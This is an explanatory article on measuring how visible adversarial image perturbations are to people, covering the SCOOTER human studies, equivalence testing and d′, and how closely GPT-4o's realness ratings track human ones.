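# Vision-language models as substitutes for human judges of adversarial image imperceptibility

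## What does it mean to call an adversarial image imperceptible?

An adversarial example is an image altered so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it while people still see the original content. The model under attack is called the victim model, and it is usually a classifier that assigns each photograph one label from a fixed list. According to *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026), Szegedy and colleagues first studied the effect systematically in 2013. They found that small and often imperceptible changes could cause misclassification, and that the same change might also fool other independently trained classifiers.

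Papers that introduce new attacks often claim that people cannot see the alteration. Testing this claim requires human raters. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025), which presents a framework for running such tests, puts the cost at about £215 per attack. A vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and answers in text, could rate nearly three thousand images for about $5. Whether its ratings could replace the human ones depends in part on what the raters have to judge, and papers use "imperceptible" for several properties.

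### The pixel limit and its problems

The classic attacks are norm-bounded, which means they limit how far pixel values may change. *DASH* (2025) gives the usual formula. The attacker looks for an image x′ that the classifier labels wrongly, subject to d(x, x′) ≤ ε, where x is the original image, d is a measure of distance and ε is the budget. Most authors use an ℓp norm for d, computed on the difference δ between the two images as (Σ|δᵢ|^p)^(1/p). With p = 2, this is the Euclidean length of δ over all pixel values. As p approaches infinity, it becomes the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single value.

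A common budget is 8/255 under the ℓ∞ norm. Digital images usually store the red, green and blue of each pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so the attacker may change each number by at most 8, about 3% of the range. A red value of 120 can become any value from 112 to 128. The attacker may change every value in the image by this much at once.

Researchers used this limit as a stand-in for invisibility largely because it was convenient. An attack algorithm improves the image in many small steps, and each step requires a quantity that a computer can calculate and differentiate. Human preferences do not directly provide one, and asking people during the search makes it very slow, as *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) points out in describing ℓp norms as an implicit proxy for human perception. The practice is also intuitive, since a picture should not look very different if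 no pixel changes much. Researchers still make this assumption. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) state that their budget of 16/255 keeps the altered image "visually indistinguishable" from the source.

The ℓp distance between two images is an unreliable guide to how visible the difference is. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) argues that a slight rotation of a photograph is almost invisible but produces a large ℓp distance, whereas some changes with a small norm are very noticeable. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) reports a behavioural study in which no value of p fitted what people perceived as a small change, though p = 3 came closest among the measures tested.

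Changes within the same limit can also differ greatly in visibility. In an experiment in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), ten participants each looked at 40 images from four attacks, all with a budget of 16/255, and picked the 20 that seemed most perturbed. They picked 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the remaining two. Because all 40 images were altered and participants had to pick exactly half, these percentages only rank the attacks against one another and do not measure how often people would notice a change unprompted.

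Some papers now use the term more carefully. *RAID* (2025), a dataset of adversarial images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, does not call its images imperceptible at any budget, on the grounds that an ℓ∞ bound alone does not quantify distortion. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) describes an 8/255 perturbation as "small" but "not strictly imperceptible", because close inspection reveals it on a minority of images.

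Unrestricted attacks drop the pixel limit. They are appealing partly because defenders have learned to cope with norm-bounded attacks, for example through adversarial training, which trains the classifier on adversarial examples. An unrestricted attack may recolour parts of a photograph or change its textures. A diffusion-based attack produces the altered image with a diffusion image generator, which can redraw much of the scene. The designers of such attacks hope that people will overlook large changes as long as the result looks natural. *Natural Color Fool* (2022), for instance, claims that colour changes are less perceptible to human eyes than texture changes. But without a pixel limit, there is not even a rough guarantee that the changes are imperceptible. *How Real Is Real?* (2024), an early abstract of the SCOOTER project, concludes that imperceptibility "can no longer be assumed"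 for these attacks and that authors should measure it.

### Three questions under one word

Researchers can measure imperceptibility by asking people at least three questions: whether they can tell the altered image from its original when the two are side by side, whether the altered image looks modified when they see it alone, and whether they still give it the right label.

Papers often don't distinguish between imperceptibility to a viewer who can see the original image and imperceptibility to one who can't. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of the field, defines imperceptibility as the difficulty people have in detecting the perturbation, but does not specify whether they can see the original. Most of the measures it lists are formulas that compare an altered image with its original. In the human studies it describes, participants try to distinguish originals from adversarial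 images.

Whether people notice that a photograph has been recoloured depends heavily on whether they can compare it with the original. The method in *ColorFool* (2019) divides a photograph into regions and keeps people, vegetation, sky and water within natural colour ranges, while other regions may take any colour. Suppose it turns a grey sofa dark green and the classifier no longer recognises a sofa. A viewer who has the original alongside will spot the difference immediately, but one who sees only the altered picture will probably not suspect a change, because green sofas exist. Both will still call the object a sofa, because people categorise objects by shape more than by colour. The attack in *Semantic Adversarial Examples* (2018) explicitly relies on this tendency.

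Now suppose a cruder attack turns the person's face green as well. The side-by-side test still rejects the image and the label test still accepts it, but the image no longer passes when seen alone. Only judging the image on its own separates the convincing recolouring from the crude one. Fazlija and colleagues show a real example of crude recolouring, a photograph of a green lizard to which the Natural Color Fool attack has added prominent, unrealistic red.

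The answers can also differ for norm-bounded attacks, although the experiments are hard to compare. Xu, Kamath and colleagues (2025) tested the side-by-side question in *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization*. They showed 26 volunteers pairs of face photographs and asked which one was perturbed, with "both images are the same" as a third option. The volunteers found the altered photograph in 35% of cases at 4/255, 60.8% at 8/255 and 88.3% at 16/255. Xu and colleagues treat the 35% as chance performance on a three-way choice and conclude that the smallest change was indistinguishable. That conclusion seems too quick, because every pair contained an altered image. A volunteer who saw no difference and answered "the same" every time would have scored zero, so some of the 35% may be real detections.

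In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) asked 330 people to judge single photographs of birds. Participants mostly missed the smallest changes but flagged more than 80% of the images altered at 8/255. In a second experiment in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks*, participants also judged images one at a time, half of them clean, and flagged only 27.4% of the altered ones at the same budget (42% at 16/255). Differences in the attacks and photographs may account for much of the gap, but the procedure probably contributed too. Redgrave and Czajka first showed participants what perturbed images look like, then showed each of them one clean and four altered versions of every photograph over the course of the survey, so anyone who remembered a cleaner version was not judging the image entirely on its own.

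Even a change within the usual pixel limit can alter an image's true label. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes an image of a house that was altered within 8/255. Human observers overwhelmingly classified the altered image as a road, and so did the model. Standard benchmarks count this as a successful attack, but if people also see a road, it is not clear that the model has made a mistake. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) makes the general point that two changes with equal ℓ∞ size can differ in whether they preserve the true label.

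### SCOOTER's definition

Fazlija and colleagues built their definition of an unrestricted adversarial example to keep these properties apart. Let x be an original image from a source distribution X, with exactly one correct label, which the victim model f assigns correctly. Let x′ be the result of a transformation that no ℓp limit on pixels characterises. Write P_H(y | x) for the distribution of labels y that human annotators give to x, and R_H(x) for the human rating of how modified x looks. Then x′ is an unrestricted adversarial example if it meets three conditions:

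1. Semantic preservation: argmax_y P_H(y | x) = argmax_y P_H(y | x′). The label that people most often give to the altered image is the one they most often give to the original.
2. Attack success: f(x′) ≠ argmax_y P_H(y | x′). The victim model gives the altered image a different label from the one people give it.
3. Δ-imperceptibility: |E[R_H(x′)] − E[R_H(x)]| ≤ Δ, for a tolerance Δ > 0. On average, people rate altered images and originals within Δ of each other.

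Without the assumptions about x, an attacker could claim success by leaving unchanged an image that the model already got wrong. The attacker could also claim success by taking an image with several acceptable labels and pushing the model from one to another.

For the third condition, raters rate each image's realness from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real), and Fazlija and colleagues set Δ at 0.2. If unaltered photographs averaged 0.9, altered ones would have to average between 0.7 and 1.1. The definition doesn't include a side-by-side comparison with the original. Raters see each image on its own, so the green sofa could pass.

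The definition refers to a single image x′, but Fazlija and colleagues test the third condition on averages over many images, so an attack can pass even if some of its images don't meet the condition. Suppose that 5% of an attack's images look so wrong that everyone rates them −2, while the rest average 0.9, the same as the originals. The overall mean falls by 0.145 points, which is still within the tolerance.

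The third condition compares altered images with the source distribution, the collection the originals came from, rather than with an absolute standard of photorealism. Fazlija and colleagues worked with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, many of them old, with low resolution, inconsistent lighting and artefacts that a modern viewer may find odd. Raters will doubt some of these photographs even when they are unaltered. Under the third condition, an altered image with flaws typical of the collection counts as a match, so it isn't penalised for flaws its original already had. The same approach extends to drawings, synthetic images and virtual-reality objects, which it would make no sense to judge by photorealism.

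A realness rating of an adversarial image means little until the same judge, human or machine, has also rated unaltered images from the same source.

### What a VLM judge has to decide

A VLM takes an image and a text prompt and returns text. To get a rating, a researcher writes the scale and the instructions into the prompt, attaches an image and asks for a number. Fazlija and colleagues did this with OpenAI's GPT-4o. They adapted the instructions they had given their human participants, sent one image per request and told the model to return only a rating between −2 and +2. Sending one image per request poses the seen-alone question more strictly than a human study does, because a human rater judges about a hundred images in a sitting and can compare each with earlier ones.

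Researchers working on adversarial examples already use language models as judges, but mostly to decide whether an attack worked, not whether the change to the image is imperceptible. Attacks on ordinary classifiers don't need a judge, because a program can compare the predicted label with the correct one. When the attacked model is a VLM, it answers in free text, so a judge has to decide whether the answer means the attack succeeded.

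Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's attack is of this type. For example, it alters a picture of a duck so that commercial VLMs describe a rusty metal object lying in water. The victim model describes both the altered image and a picture of the target scene, and an automatic judge called GPTScore rates how similar the two descriptions are. An attempt counts as a success if the similarity is at least 0.3. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy checked this judge on 300 outputs, 100 each from GPT-5, Gemini-3.5-Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Three annotators, who did not know the judge's verdicts, decided whether each output matched the intended target. The judge agreed with their majority vote on 93.7% of the outputs, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81.

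Kappa corrects raw agreement for the agreement expected by chance. The humans counted 77.7% of the attempts as successes and the judge counted 79.3%. If both had labeled attempts at random at those rates, they would both have chosen success about 62% of the time and failure about 5% of the time, agreeing on roughly 66% of cases. Kappa is the agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance: (0.937 − 0.662) / (1 − 0.662) ≈ 0.81. For GPT-5 alone, raw agreement was higher, at 95%, but kappa was only 0.64 because the humans and the judge each called more than 90% of the attempts successful, which put chance agreement at about 86%.

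This is good evidence that an automatic judge can score this kind of attack success, but not that it can score imperceptibility. The judge compared two pieces of text without access to the altered image, so an image covered in obvious noise would have counted as a success if the victim's description matched the target. The annotators also assessed only the victim's text, so the 93.7% doesn't reflect any human judgment of whether the images looked modified. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy measured imperceptibility only with pixel norms and a full-reference metric, which scores an altered image by comparing it with its original. Their budget was 16/255. In Xu and colleagues' test of a different attack at the same budget, volunteers picked out the altered photograph almost nine times in ten.

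## How is human judgement of these images measured, and what does it show?

To test an attack under SCOOTER's definition, researchers need ratings of altered and unaltered images from people who can see colour, understand the task and pay attention. Fazlija and colleagues recruited raters on Prolific, an online service that pays people to take part in studies, and ran a separate study for each of six attacks. 346 people completed the procedure: 74 for the first attack, 61 for each of the next two and 50 for each of the last three.

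### From recruitment to rating

The colour test comes first, because most unrestricted attacks change colours and a colour-blind rater would probably miss some of the changes. Participants see five images in which coloured dots may form a digit, and one wrong answer ends their participation. Many people who had declared normal colour vision failed. Fazlija and colleagues suspect that some were inattentive rather than colour-blind, because they never chose "no digit".

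Participants then read that a real image is a photograph of a scene as it naturally exists, while a modified one may have a filter, new colours, noise, unusually sharp edges, or an added or missing object. They also read a warning that the photographs date from the early 2000s and that indoor lighting can give a real picture an odd tint.

Participants then take a comprehension check with six pairs of images, each containing one real and one modified photograph. To pass, they must identify the modified photograph in at least five pairs, which someone guessing would do about 11% of the time. Fazlija and colleagues modified the images by hand in a photo editor. Using the attacks instead might have taught participants to recognise the traces of one method.

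In the main part, each person rates 106 images, shown one at a time. Fifty are unaltered photographs, fifty come from the attack under study and six are attention checks. The software draws the two sets of fifty independently from 2,966 photographs and their altered versions. An average of only 0.84 altered images per session (50 × 50/2,966) have their original in the same session, so participants can rarely compare the two.

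Three of the six attention checks are heavily corrupted images that no attentive person would call real. The other three are photographs with a written instruction to choose a particular answer. Anyone who fails two checks is excluded.

The realness scale has five points, with "unsure" (0) in the middle. Earlier studies often forced a choice between "modified" and "unmodified". The five-point scale also records how confident people are, so mild suspicion counts for less than certainty.

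These raters were more alert than ordinary viewers. The advertisement asked "How good are you at detecting modified images?", and participants could earn a place on a leaderboard by rating more images correctly. They had also just shown that they could spot edits. A low rating therefore means that people looking for alterations tend to find them, though someone scrolling past the same picture might not notice any.

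Fazlija and colleagues took their photographs from ImageNet's validation set. In line with their definition, they kept those that had a single correct label and that the victim model recognised with high confidence. They then inspected the candidates by hand and removed or cropped those with watermarks, coloured frames, filters or visible noise, because raters might have correctly marked such photographs as modified even though they had not been attacked.

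### Testing for equivalence

The usual statistical test for a difference between two averages gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the true averages were the same. Researchers usually call a difference significant when the p-value is below 0.05.

Finding no significant difference between altered and unaltered images on this test does not show that an attack is imperceptible, because a small or noisy study will often miss even a large difference. Treating such a result as evidence of imperceptibility would reward authors for recruiting fewer raters. For example, if a handful of raters produce a rating gap (the mean rating of real images minus that of adversarial images) of 0.5, with a standard error of 0.4, the difference is not significant. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.3 to 1.3, so the data are compatible with both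 an invisible attack and a very obvious one.

Fazlija and colleagues instead use an equivalence test known as TOST, short for "two one-sided tests". It assumes that the averages differ by more than a set margin and asks whether the data rule this out. With a margin of 0.2, there are two possibilities to reject:

- Real images score at least 0.2 higher than adversarial ones (gap ≥ 0.2).
- Adversarial images score at least 0.2 higher than real ones (gap ≤ −0.2).

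Each test divides the distance between the observed gap and the margin by the standard error. The attack passes only if both p-values are below 0.05. With an observed gap of 0.05 and a standard error of 0.08, the upper test gives (0.05 − 0.2)/0.08 ≈ −1.9 and the lower one (0.05 + 0.2)/0.08 ≈ 3.1. In a large sample, the p-values are about 0.03 and 0.001, so the attack passes. If the observed gap were 0.10, the upper p-value would rise to about 0.11. The attack would then fail even though the observed gap is inside the margin, because the data could not rule out a true gap outside it. Under this test, a small study makes it harder to claim imperceptibility.

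The standard error needs some care. Fifty people who each rate 100 images produce 5,000 ratings, but these are not 5,000 independent pieces of evidence. Some people distrust everything they see, and some photographs look odd to everyone. Fazlija and colleagues therefore fit a linear mixed-effects model before they run the test. In its usual form for such data, the rating that person i gives to image j is

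r_ij = β₀ + β₁a_j + u_i + v_j + e_ij

Here a_j is 1 for an adversarial image and 0 for a real one, u_i is how readily person i rates images as real, v_j is how real image j looks to people in general, and e_ij is the remaining noise. The coefficient β₁ estimates the change in rating when an image is adversarial, so the rating gap, which is how much lower adversarial images score, is −β₁. Its standard error accounts for the variation expected if another study used different people and images.

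### Where the 0.2 margin comes from

The margin of 0.2 comes from a simulation. For each of the first three studies, Fazlija and colleagues drew 50 million random groups of 50 participants and calculated each group's mean rating of the real images. The group means varied most in the first study, from 0.748 to 1.114, while the full sample had a mean of 0.921. The largest deviation was therefore about 0.19, which they rounded to 0.2. The margin is meant to keep an attack from failing because of a difference that could arise from the choice of raters alone.

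The 0.2 margin therefore measures sampling noise. It doesn't show that people would regard a difference of 0.2 as negligible, though the difference is small in practical terms, equivalent to one rating in five dropping by a single step. The simulation probably also understates the noise, because any two groups of 50 drawn from the same 74 people share at least 26 members, and with 61 people they share at least 39. They therefore resemble each other more than two newly recruited groups would. For the first three attacks, the margin also came from the same data that Fazlija and colleagues then tested. These problems would make a close result disputable, but none of their results was close.

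### The six attacks and their visible traces

Three of the attacks change colours:

- **SemAdv**, the attack from *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, is the oldest and simplest. It shifts the hue and saturation of the whole picture and leaves the brightness alone. The results often have a subtle greyish cast.
- **cAdv** divides the picture into regions and recolours some of them with a model built for colourising photographs. It tends to leave distinctive patches of colour.
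- **NCF**, short for Natural Color Fool, also works by region but takes its colours from a collection of real scenes. Despite this, it often puts very prominent colour across the entire image.

The other three use a diffusion image generator. They alter the generator's compressed internal description of the photograph or steer how it produces an image, so small adjustments can change shapes and textures as well as colours.

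- **DiffAttack** tries to preserve the layout of the scene. It mostly changes edges in the background, and often produces unrealistically smooth surfaces or damages written text.
- **AdvPP** balances two aims, fooling the classifier and staying close to the meaning of the original. It slightly sharpens edges and deforms objects in the background.
- **ACA** produces what is effectively a new picture, with only a vague resemblance to the original. The main object often looks abstract, and the background loses much of its detail.

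Fazlija and colleagues expected the more sophisticated attacks to be more convincing. In a later study with 50 raters, they also tested a seventh attack, GA-DMI-FSA. Unlike the first six, which can use the victim model's internals while altering an image, GA-DMI-FSA has no access to them. It is a transfer-based attack, which prepares images against other classifiers in the hope that the images will also fool the victim.

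### What the ratings show

All seven attacks failed the equivalence test. The attack success rate in the table is the share of the 2,966 photographs whose altered versions fooled the victim model. People rated only the altered images that fooled it.

| Attack | Attack success rate | Mean rating, adversarial | Mean rating, real | Rating gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
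| cAdv | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| NCF | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |
| GA-DMI-FSA | 3.6% | −0.52 | 0.49 | 1.01 |

AdvPP came closest of the six main attacks. Its adversarial images had an average rating of −0.519, about halfway between "unsure" and "probably modified", while the real images in the same study averaged 0.587. That gap of 1.106 is more than five times the margin. NCF's gap was 2.72, more than thirteen times the margin, on a scale that spans only four points.

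The p-values indicate that people can see the changes made by each of the six main attacks. For each attack, the p-value for the hypothesis that the gap is at least 0.2 rounds to 1.000. A one-sided test in the opposite direction would have a p-value close to zero, which is strong evidence that the true gap is larger than 0.2. Failing the equivalence test would not be enough to show this, since a study can also fail because it has too little data.

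The seventh study shows why the size of the gap matters as well as the verdict. Only 108 of GA-DMI-FSA's images fooled the victim model, so the estimate is less precise. The two reported p-values imply a standard error of about 0.2 and a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.6 to 1.4. The whole interval is above the margin, so people did notice these changes. But with a standard error this large, the attack would have failed the test even if the observed gap had been zero, so a study of this size could not have shown that an attack was imperceptible.

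### Why real photographs scored lower in some studies

Real photographs averaged between 0.92 and 1.03 in four of the six main studies. They averaged less in the other two, ACA (0.72) and AdvPP (0.59), and in the later GA-DMI-FSA study (0.49), although every study drew them from the same pool. Participants in the ACA and AdvPP studies also took longer, at about 8.3 seconds per image compared with 5.9 to 6.6 seconds in the other four main studies.

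Fazlija and colleagues think that the less obvious alterations made people scrutinise every image more closely and lose confidence in the real ones. Someone who sees bright red lizards among ordinary photographs quickly learns what a modified image looks like and can be fairly sure that the other pictures are genuine. When the signs are a deformed fence or a slightly sharp edge, an old photograph with poor lighting starts to look suspicious. This explanation is plausible and fits the longer times, but the studies did not test it directly, because each used different people and Fazlija and colleagues did not assign participants to attacks at random.

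Whatever the cause, the average rating for real photographs moved by up to 0.54 between studies, far more than the 0.2 margin, so researchers can't reuse one study's ratings of real images as the baseline for another. Ranking attacks by the mean rating of their adversarial images can also give the wrong order. SemAdv's images scored slightly higher than ACA's (−1.06 compared with −1.16), but ACA has the smaller gap between adversarial images and real photographs because raters in its study also scored the real photographs lower. Fazlija and colleagues judge the two attacks about equally successful.

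ACA redraws the whole picture, while SemAdv only shifts its colours, but ACA's result shows little benefit from the more sophisticated method. The diffusion-based attacks did better on average than the colour attacks, although SemAdv had a smaller gap than DiffAttack.

### Visibility and success against the classifier

The attacks that people found hardest to detect were also the least effective. AdvPP fooled the victim model with 8.1% of the photographs and GA-DMI-FSA with 3.6%, while NCF, the most visible attack, fooled it with 92.2%.

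Fazlija and colleagues conclude that success against the classifier does not correlate with imperceptibility, but their figures seem to show a trade-off between the two. Across the seven attacks, the rank correlation between success rate and rating gap is about 0.82, so attacks that fool the classifier more often tend to be more visible. Seven attacks are too few for a firm conclusion, and ACA is a partial exception, with a fairly high success rate and the third-smallest gap. Still, reporting only the success rate may well favor attacks that change the image more.

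### Why a flag rate needs a false-alarm rate

Many papers report how often people flagged an altered image as altered, which is a simpler measure than a rating gap. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* reports that people flagged 42% of altered images at 16/255 and 27.4% at 8/255. The paper presents the 42% figure as good news for the attack, since 58% of the altered images passed the human check even though participants knew to look for changes.

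A flag rate depends on both how visible the changes are and how willing people are to say "altered". Signal detection theory, a standard method in the psychology of perception, separates the two. It assumes that every image gives the viewer some impression of having been altered, and that the strength of this impression follows a bell curve for unaltered images and another of the same width, centred on a higher value, for altered images. The viewer says "altered" whenever the impression is stronger than some personal threshold.

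The distance between the two curves, in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime"). It measures how well people can tell the two kinds of image apart, wherever they set the threshold. Two observed rates are enough to calculate it:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the hit rate, the share of altered images that people flag. F is the false-alarm rate, the share of unaltered images that they flag. z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.02) is about −2.05.

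Participants flagged 42% of the altered images and correctly identified 98% of the unaltered ones, so the false-alarm rate was about 2% and d′ = −0.20 + 2.05 = 1.85. The same hit rate would indicate less ability if false alarms were more common. With a false-alarm rate of 20%, d′ would be 0.64, which is weak but better than chance. If people also flagged 42% of the unaltered images, d′ would be 0, which is no better than chance.

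The changes were far from imperceptible. The participants were very reluctant to call an image altered, but in a set where half the images were altered, they were right about 95% of the time when they did. With the same d′ and a threshold halfway between the two curves, they would have flagged about 82% of the altered images and 18% of the unaltered ones. The headline figure would then have been almost twice as high, even though the changes were exactly as visible.

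At 8/255, d′ fell to 0.88, so the changes were much harder to see than at 16/255, though people still did better than chance. They correctly identified 93.1% of the unaltered images, a false-alarm rate of about 6.9%, which was higher than at 16/255. Raters in the AdvPP and ACA studies likewise had less confidence in real photographs. In both cases, people seem to have become more suspicious of unaltered images when the alterations were subtler.

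The same calculation works for other studies that report a clean baseline. Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space*, tested attacks that protect portraits from software that swaps faces. Seventy-two participants scored how noticeable the artefacts in each picture were, from 1 to 5. Unaltered portraits received a 4 or 5 in 7.4% of ratings. The team's own attack, AIR, which relights the face and adds slight noise, received a 4 or 5 in 34.5%, and two older attacks, CMUA and Disrupt Attack, in 61.1% and 74.1%. If a score of 4 or 5 counts as a flag, all five results fit on one scale:

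| Attack | Altered images flagged | Unaltered images flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack-V2 at 8/255 | 27.4% | 6.9% | 0.88 |
| AIR | 34.5% | 7.4% | 1.05 |
| CMUA | 61.1% | 7.4% | 1.73 |
| M-Attack-V2 at 16/255 | 42% | 2% | 1.85 |
| Disrupt Attack | 74.1% | 7.4% | 2.09 |

M-Attack-V2, the attack from *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks*, looks slightly more visible at 16/255 than CMUA once false alarms are included. By flag rates alone, it looks much less visible (42% compared with 61.1%).

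I would not rely much on the exact order. The two teams used different pictures and asked different questions, and when the false-alarm rate is very low, small changes in it shift d′ substantially. Each participant in the M-Attack-V2 study saw only 25 unaltered images, so a false-alarm rate of 2% is one mistake per two participants. If the true rate were 1%, d′ would be 2.12, and at 4% it would be 1.55.

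The rating gap in SCOOTER deals with the same problem. A generally suspicious person rates both kinds of image lower, and subtracting one mean from the other cancels most of this effect. Dividing the gap by the typical spread of the ratings makes it roughly comparable with d′. The result is about 2.5 for cAdv, the only attack for which SCOOTER reports both standard deviations, and about 1.7 over all six main studies together, which is close to the value for M-Attack-V2 at 16/255. So a norm-bounded attack with a flag rate of only 42% may be about as easy to detect as a typical unrestricted one.

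### How far the results apply

The participants' median age was 29 and South Africans were overrepresented, so the sample did not represent the general public. Ratings differed somewhat between age groups, but no group's averages reversed the overall finding. Loosening the comprehension check also made little difference. When Fazlija and colleagues added seven people to the cAdv study who had got only four of the six pairs right, both means moved by less than 0.03.

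Participants used their own computers, with screens of varying resolution. They were asked to use full brightness and no colour filters, but nobody could check that they did. Poor screens probably make fine detail harder to see, so they are more likely to have hidden alterations than to have made people think they saw them. Poor screens also can't easily explain the large gaps between judgements of real and adversarial images, because each person judged both on the same screen.

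A more important gap is that participants rated only realness and never said what the images showed. The study therefore tests the third condition of the SCOOTER definition but not the first, which is that people still give the altered image its original label. This condition probably holds for colour changes, but it is less safe to assume for ACA, whose images can be abstract and only vaguely resemble the originals.

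The choice of victim model also matters. All the images had to fool a single classifier, a version of the widely used ResNet-50 adversarially trained to resist changes of up to 4/255. Attacks may have to alter the picture more to fool such a model, and Fazlija and colleagues see this as a more demanding and realistic test. They also note that the typical traces of the colour attacks are visible in the sample images from the original papers, but less pronounced there. The tougher victim may be one reason for the difference, and the original authors may also have picked flattering examples.

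To check whether the results depend on this one model, Fazlija and colleagues showed the images from the six main attacks to four other classifiers without adversarial training. For each attack, they compared an image's mean human rating with the number of these classifiers it fooled. The rank correlations were all close to zero, between −0.16 and 0.08, which they take as a sign that the findings are not specific to the attacked model. This doesn't fully answer the question, because every image was made to fool the robust model. Attacks on an ordinary classifier might succeed with smaller changes, which people might find harder to see. Testing this would require new images and new human ratings.

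## How closely did GPT-4o's ratings follow the human ones?

In 2025, Fazlija and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same task as their human participants to see whether a cheaper judge would reach similar ratings, and compared the averages. OpenAI has since released newer models, so the results describe GPT-4o and not VLMs in general.

### What GPT-4o received

GPT-4o rated all 2,966 unaltered photographs and all 6,924 altered images that had fooled the victim model in the six main attacks. The human studies covered 5,619 of those altered images, because each participant rated only a random selection.

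GPT-4o received its instructions in a system prompt, which is text that a developer sends with each request to set the model's task. The prompt defined all five points of the scale, from −2 for "clear evidence of manipulation" to +2 for "clear evidence of being unmodified". It also listed the same kinds of modification as the human instructions and repeated their warnings about photo quality.

GPT-4o had less preparation than the participants. Its prompt contained only text, while the participants saw pairs of real and modified example photographs and passed a comprehension check. GPT-4o also saw only one image per request, so it couldn't learn what a particular attack tends to do.

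Because GPT-4o returned only a number, a request cost about $0.0017 at OpenAI's June 2025 prices. Rating all 9,890 images would have cost about $16, compared with $293 (£215) for a single human study. But without reasons, the output doesn't show whether GPT-4o rated an altered image as real because it missed the change or because it detected it and rated it as natural.

### The ratings for each attack

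The number of images in the table follows from each attack's success rate. The human average for real photographs combines all six studies.

| Images | Number | Human mean | GPT-4o mean | GPT-4o standard deviation | GPT-4o accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 2,966 | 0.87 | 1.81 | 0.63 | 95.8% |
| SemAdv | 422 | −1.06 | −0.91 | 0.90 | 89.1% |
| cAdv | 914 | −1.67 | −1.41 | 0.94 | 90.2% |
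| NCF | 2,736 | −1.69 | −1.50 | 0.67 | 94.7% |
| DiffAttack | 1,341 | −1.39 | −1.51 | 0.99 | 88.7% |
| AdvPP | 241 | −0.52 | 0.50 | 1.52 | 29.5% |
| ACA | 1,270 | −1.16 | −0.63 | 1.50 | 61.4% |

Accuracy is the share of ratings that are above zero for a real photograph or below zero for an altered image. A rating of 0 ("unsure") always counts as wrong, so a model that answered "unsure" every time would have an accuracy of 0%, worse than a coin toss. Accuracy also does not measure confidence, since −1 and −2 are equally correct for an altered image.

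GPT-4o gave a negative rating to 71 of the 241 AdvPP images. The other 170 could in principle have been mostly "unsure", which would be a much milder failure than calling them real. Fazlija and colleagues don't report how often GPT-4o chose each step of the scale, but their figures narrow it down. Suppose GPT-4o always answered with a whole number, and write p₋₂, p₋₁, p₀, p₁ and p₂ for the shares of the five possible ratings. For AdvPP:

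- p₋₂ + p₋₁ + p₀ + p₁ + p₂ = 1, because the shares cover all the images.
- p₋₂ + p₋₁ = 0.2946, which is the accuracy.
- −2p₋₂ − p₋₁ + p₁ + 2p₂ = 0.4979, which is the mean.
- 4p₋₂ + p₋₁ + p₁ + 4p₂ = 1.5165² + 0.4979² ≈ 2.548, because the average of the squared ratings equals the squared standard deviation plus the squared mean.

Four equations can't determine five unknowns exactly, but the possible ranges are fairly narrow because no share can be negative. GPT-4o must have rated between 30% and 46% of the AdvPP images "definitely real", between 13% and 21% "definitely modified", and at most 24% "unsure". It placed many images at one end of the scale or the other, so the average of 0.50 is a poor description of a typical rating.

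By the same calculation, GPT-4o rated about 88% or 89% of the real photographs "definitely real", while people's average rating for them was slightly below "probably real".

The published averages also allow four comparisons between GPT-4o and people that Fazlija and colleagues did not make: the level of the ratings, the order of the attacks, the overall accuracy and the verdict on each attack.

### Level: GPT-4o was more lenient on five attacks

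GPT-4o's average rating was higher than the human average for every attack except DiffAttack, which it rated 0.12 points lower. It was higher by 0.16 points for SemAdv, 0.19 for NCF and 0.27 for cAdv. These differences are small, given that people's average rating for real photographs varied by up to 0.54 points between studies. The difference was 0.53 points for ACA and 1.02 for AdvPP, which is just over one step on the scale.

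But GPT-4o was also more lenient on unaltered photographs, with an average rating 0.93 points above the combined human average. Participants in the AdvPP study were unusually doubtful about these photographs and gave them an average of only 0.59, which is 1.22 points below GPT-4o's. Compared with these participants, GPT-4o was even more lenient on the unaltered photographs than on the altered ones.

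Subtracting a constant from GPT-4o's ratings would not correct this. Subtracting 0.93 would lower AdvPP's rating to −0.43, close to the human −0.52, but it would also lower NCF's to −2.43, below the bottom of the scale. GPT-4o gave ratings at the top of the scale much more often than people did, while near the bottom the two mostly agreed.

### Order: similar, but six attacks are too few

A researcher who only wants to know which of several attacks is the least visible doesn't need the levels to match. From the most to the least real-looking, the orders were:

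| Place | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AdvPP | AdvPP |
| 2 | SemAdv | ACA |
| 3 | ACA | SemAdv |
| 4 | DiffAttack | cAdv |
| 5 | cAdv | NCF |
| 6 | NCF | DiffAttack |

GPT-4o's ratings and the human ratings put the same attack first and the same three attacks in the top half. They ordered 12 of the 15 pairs of attacks the same way.

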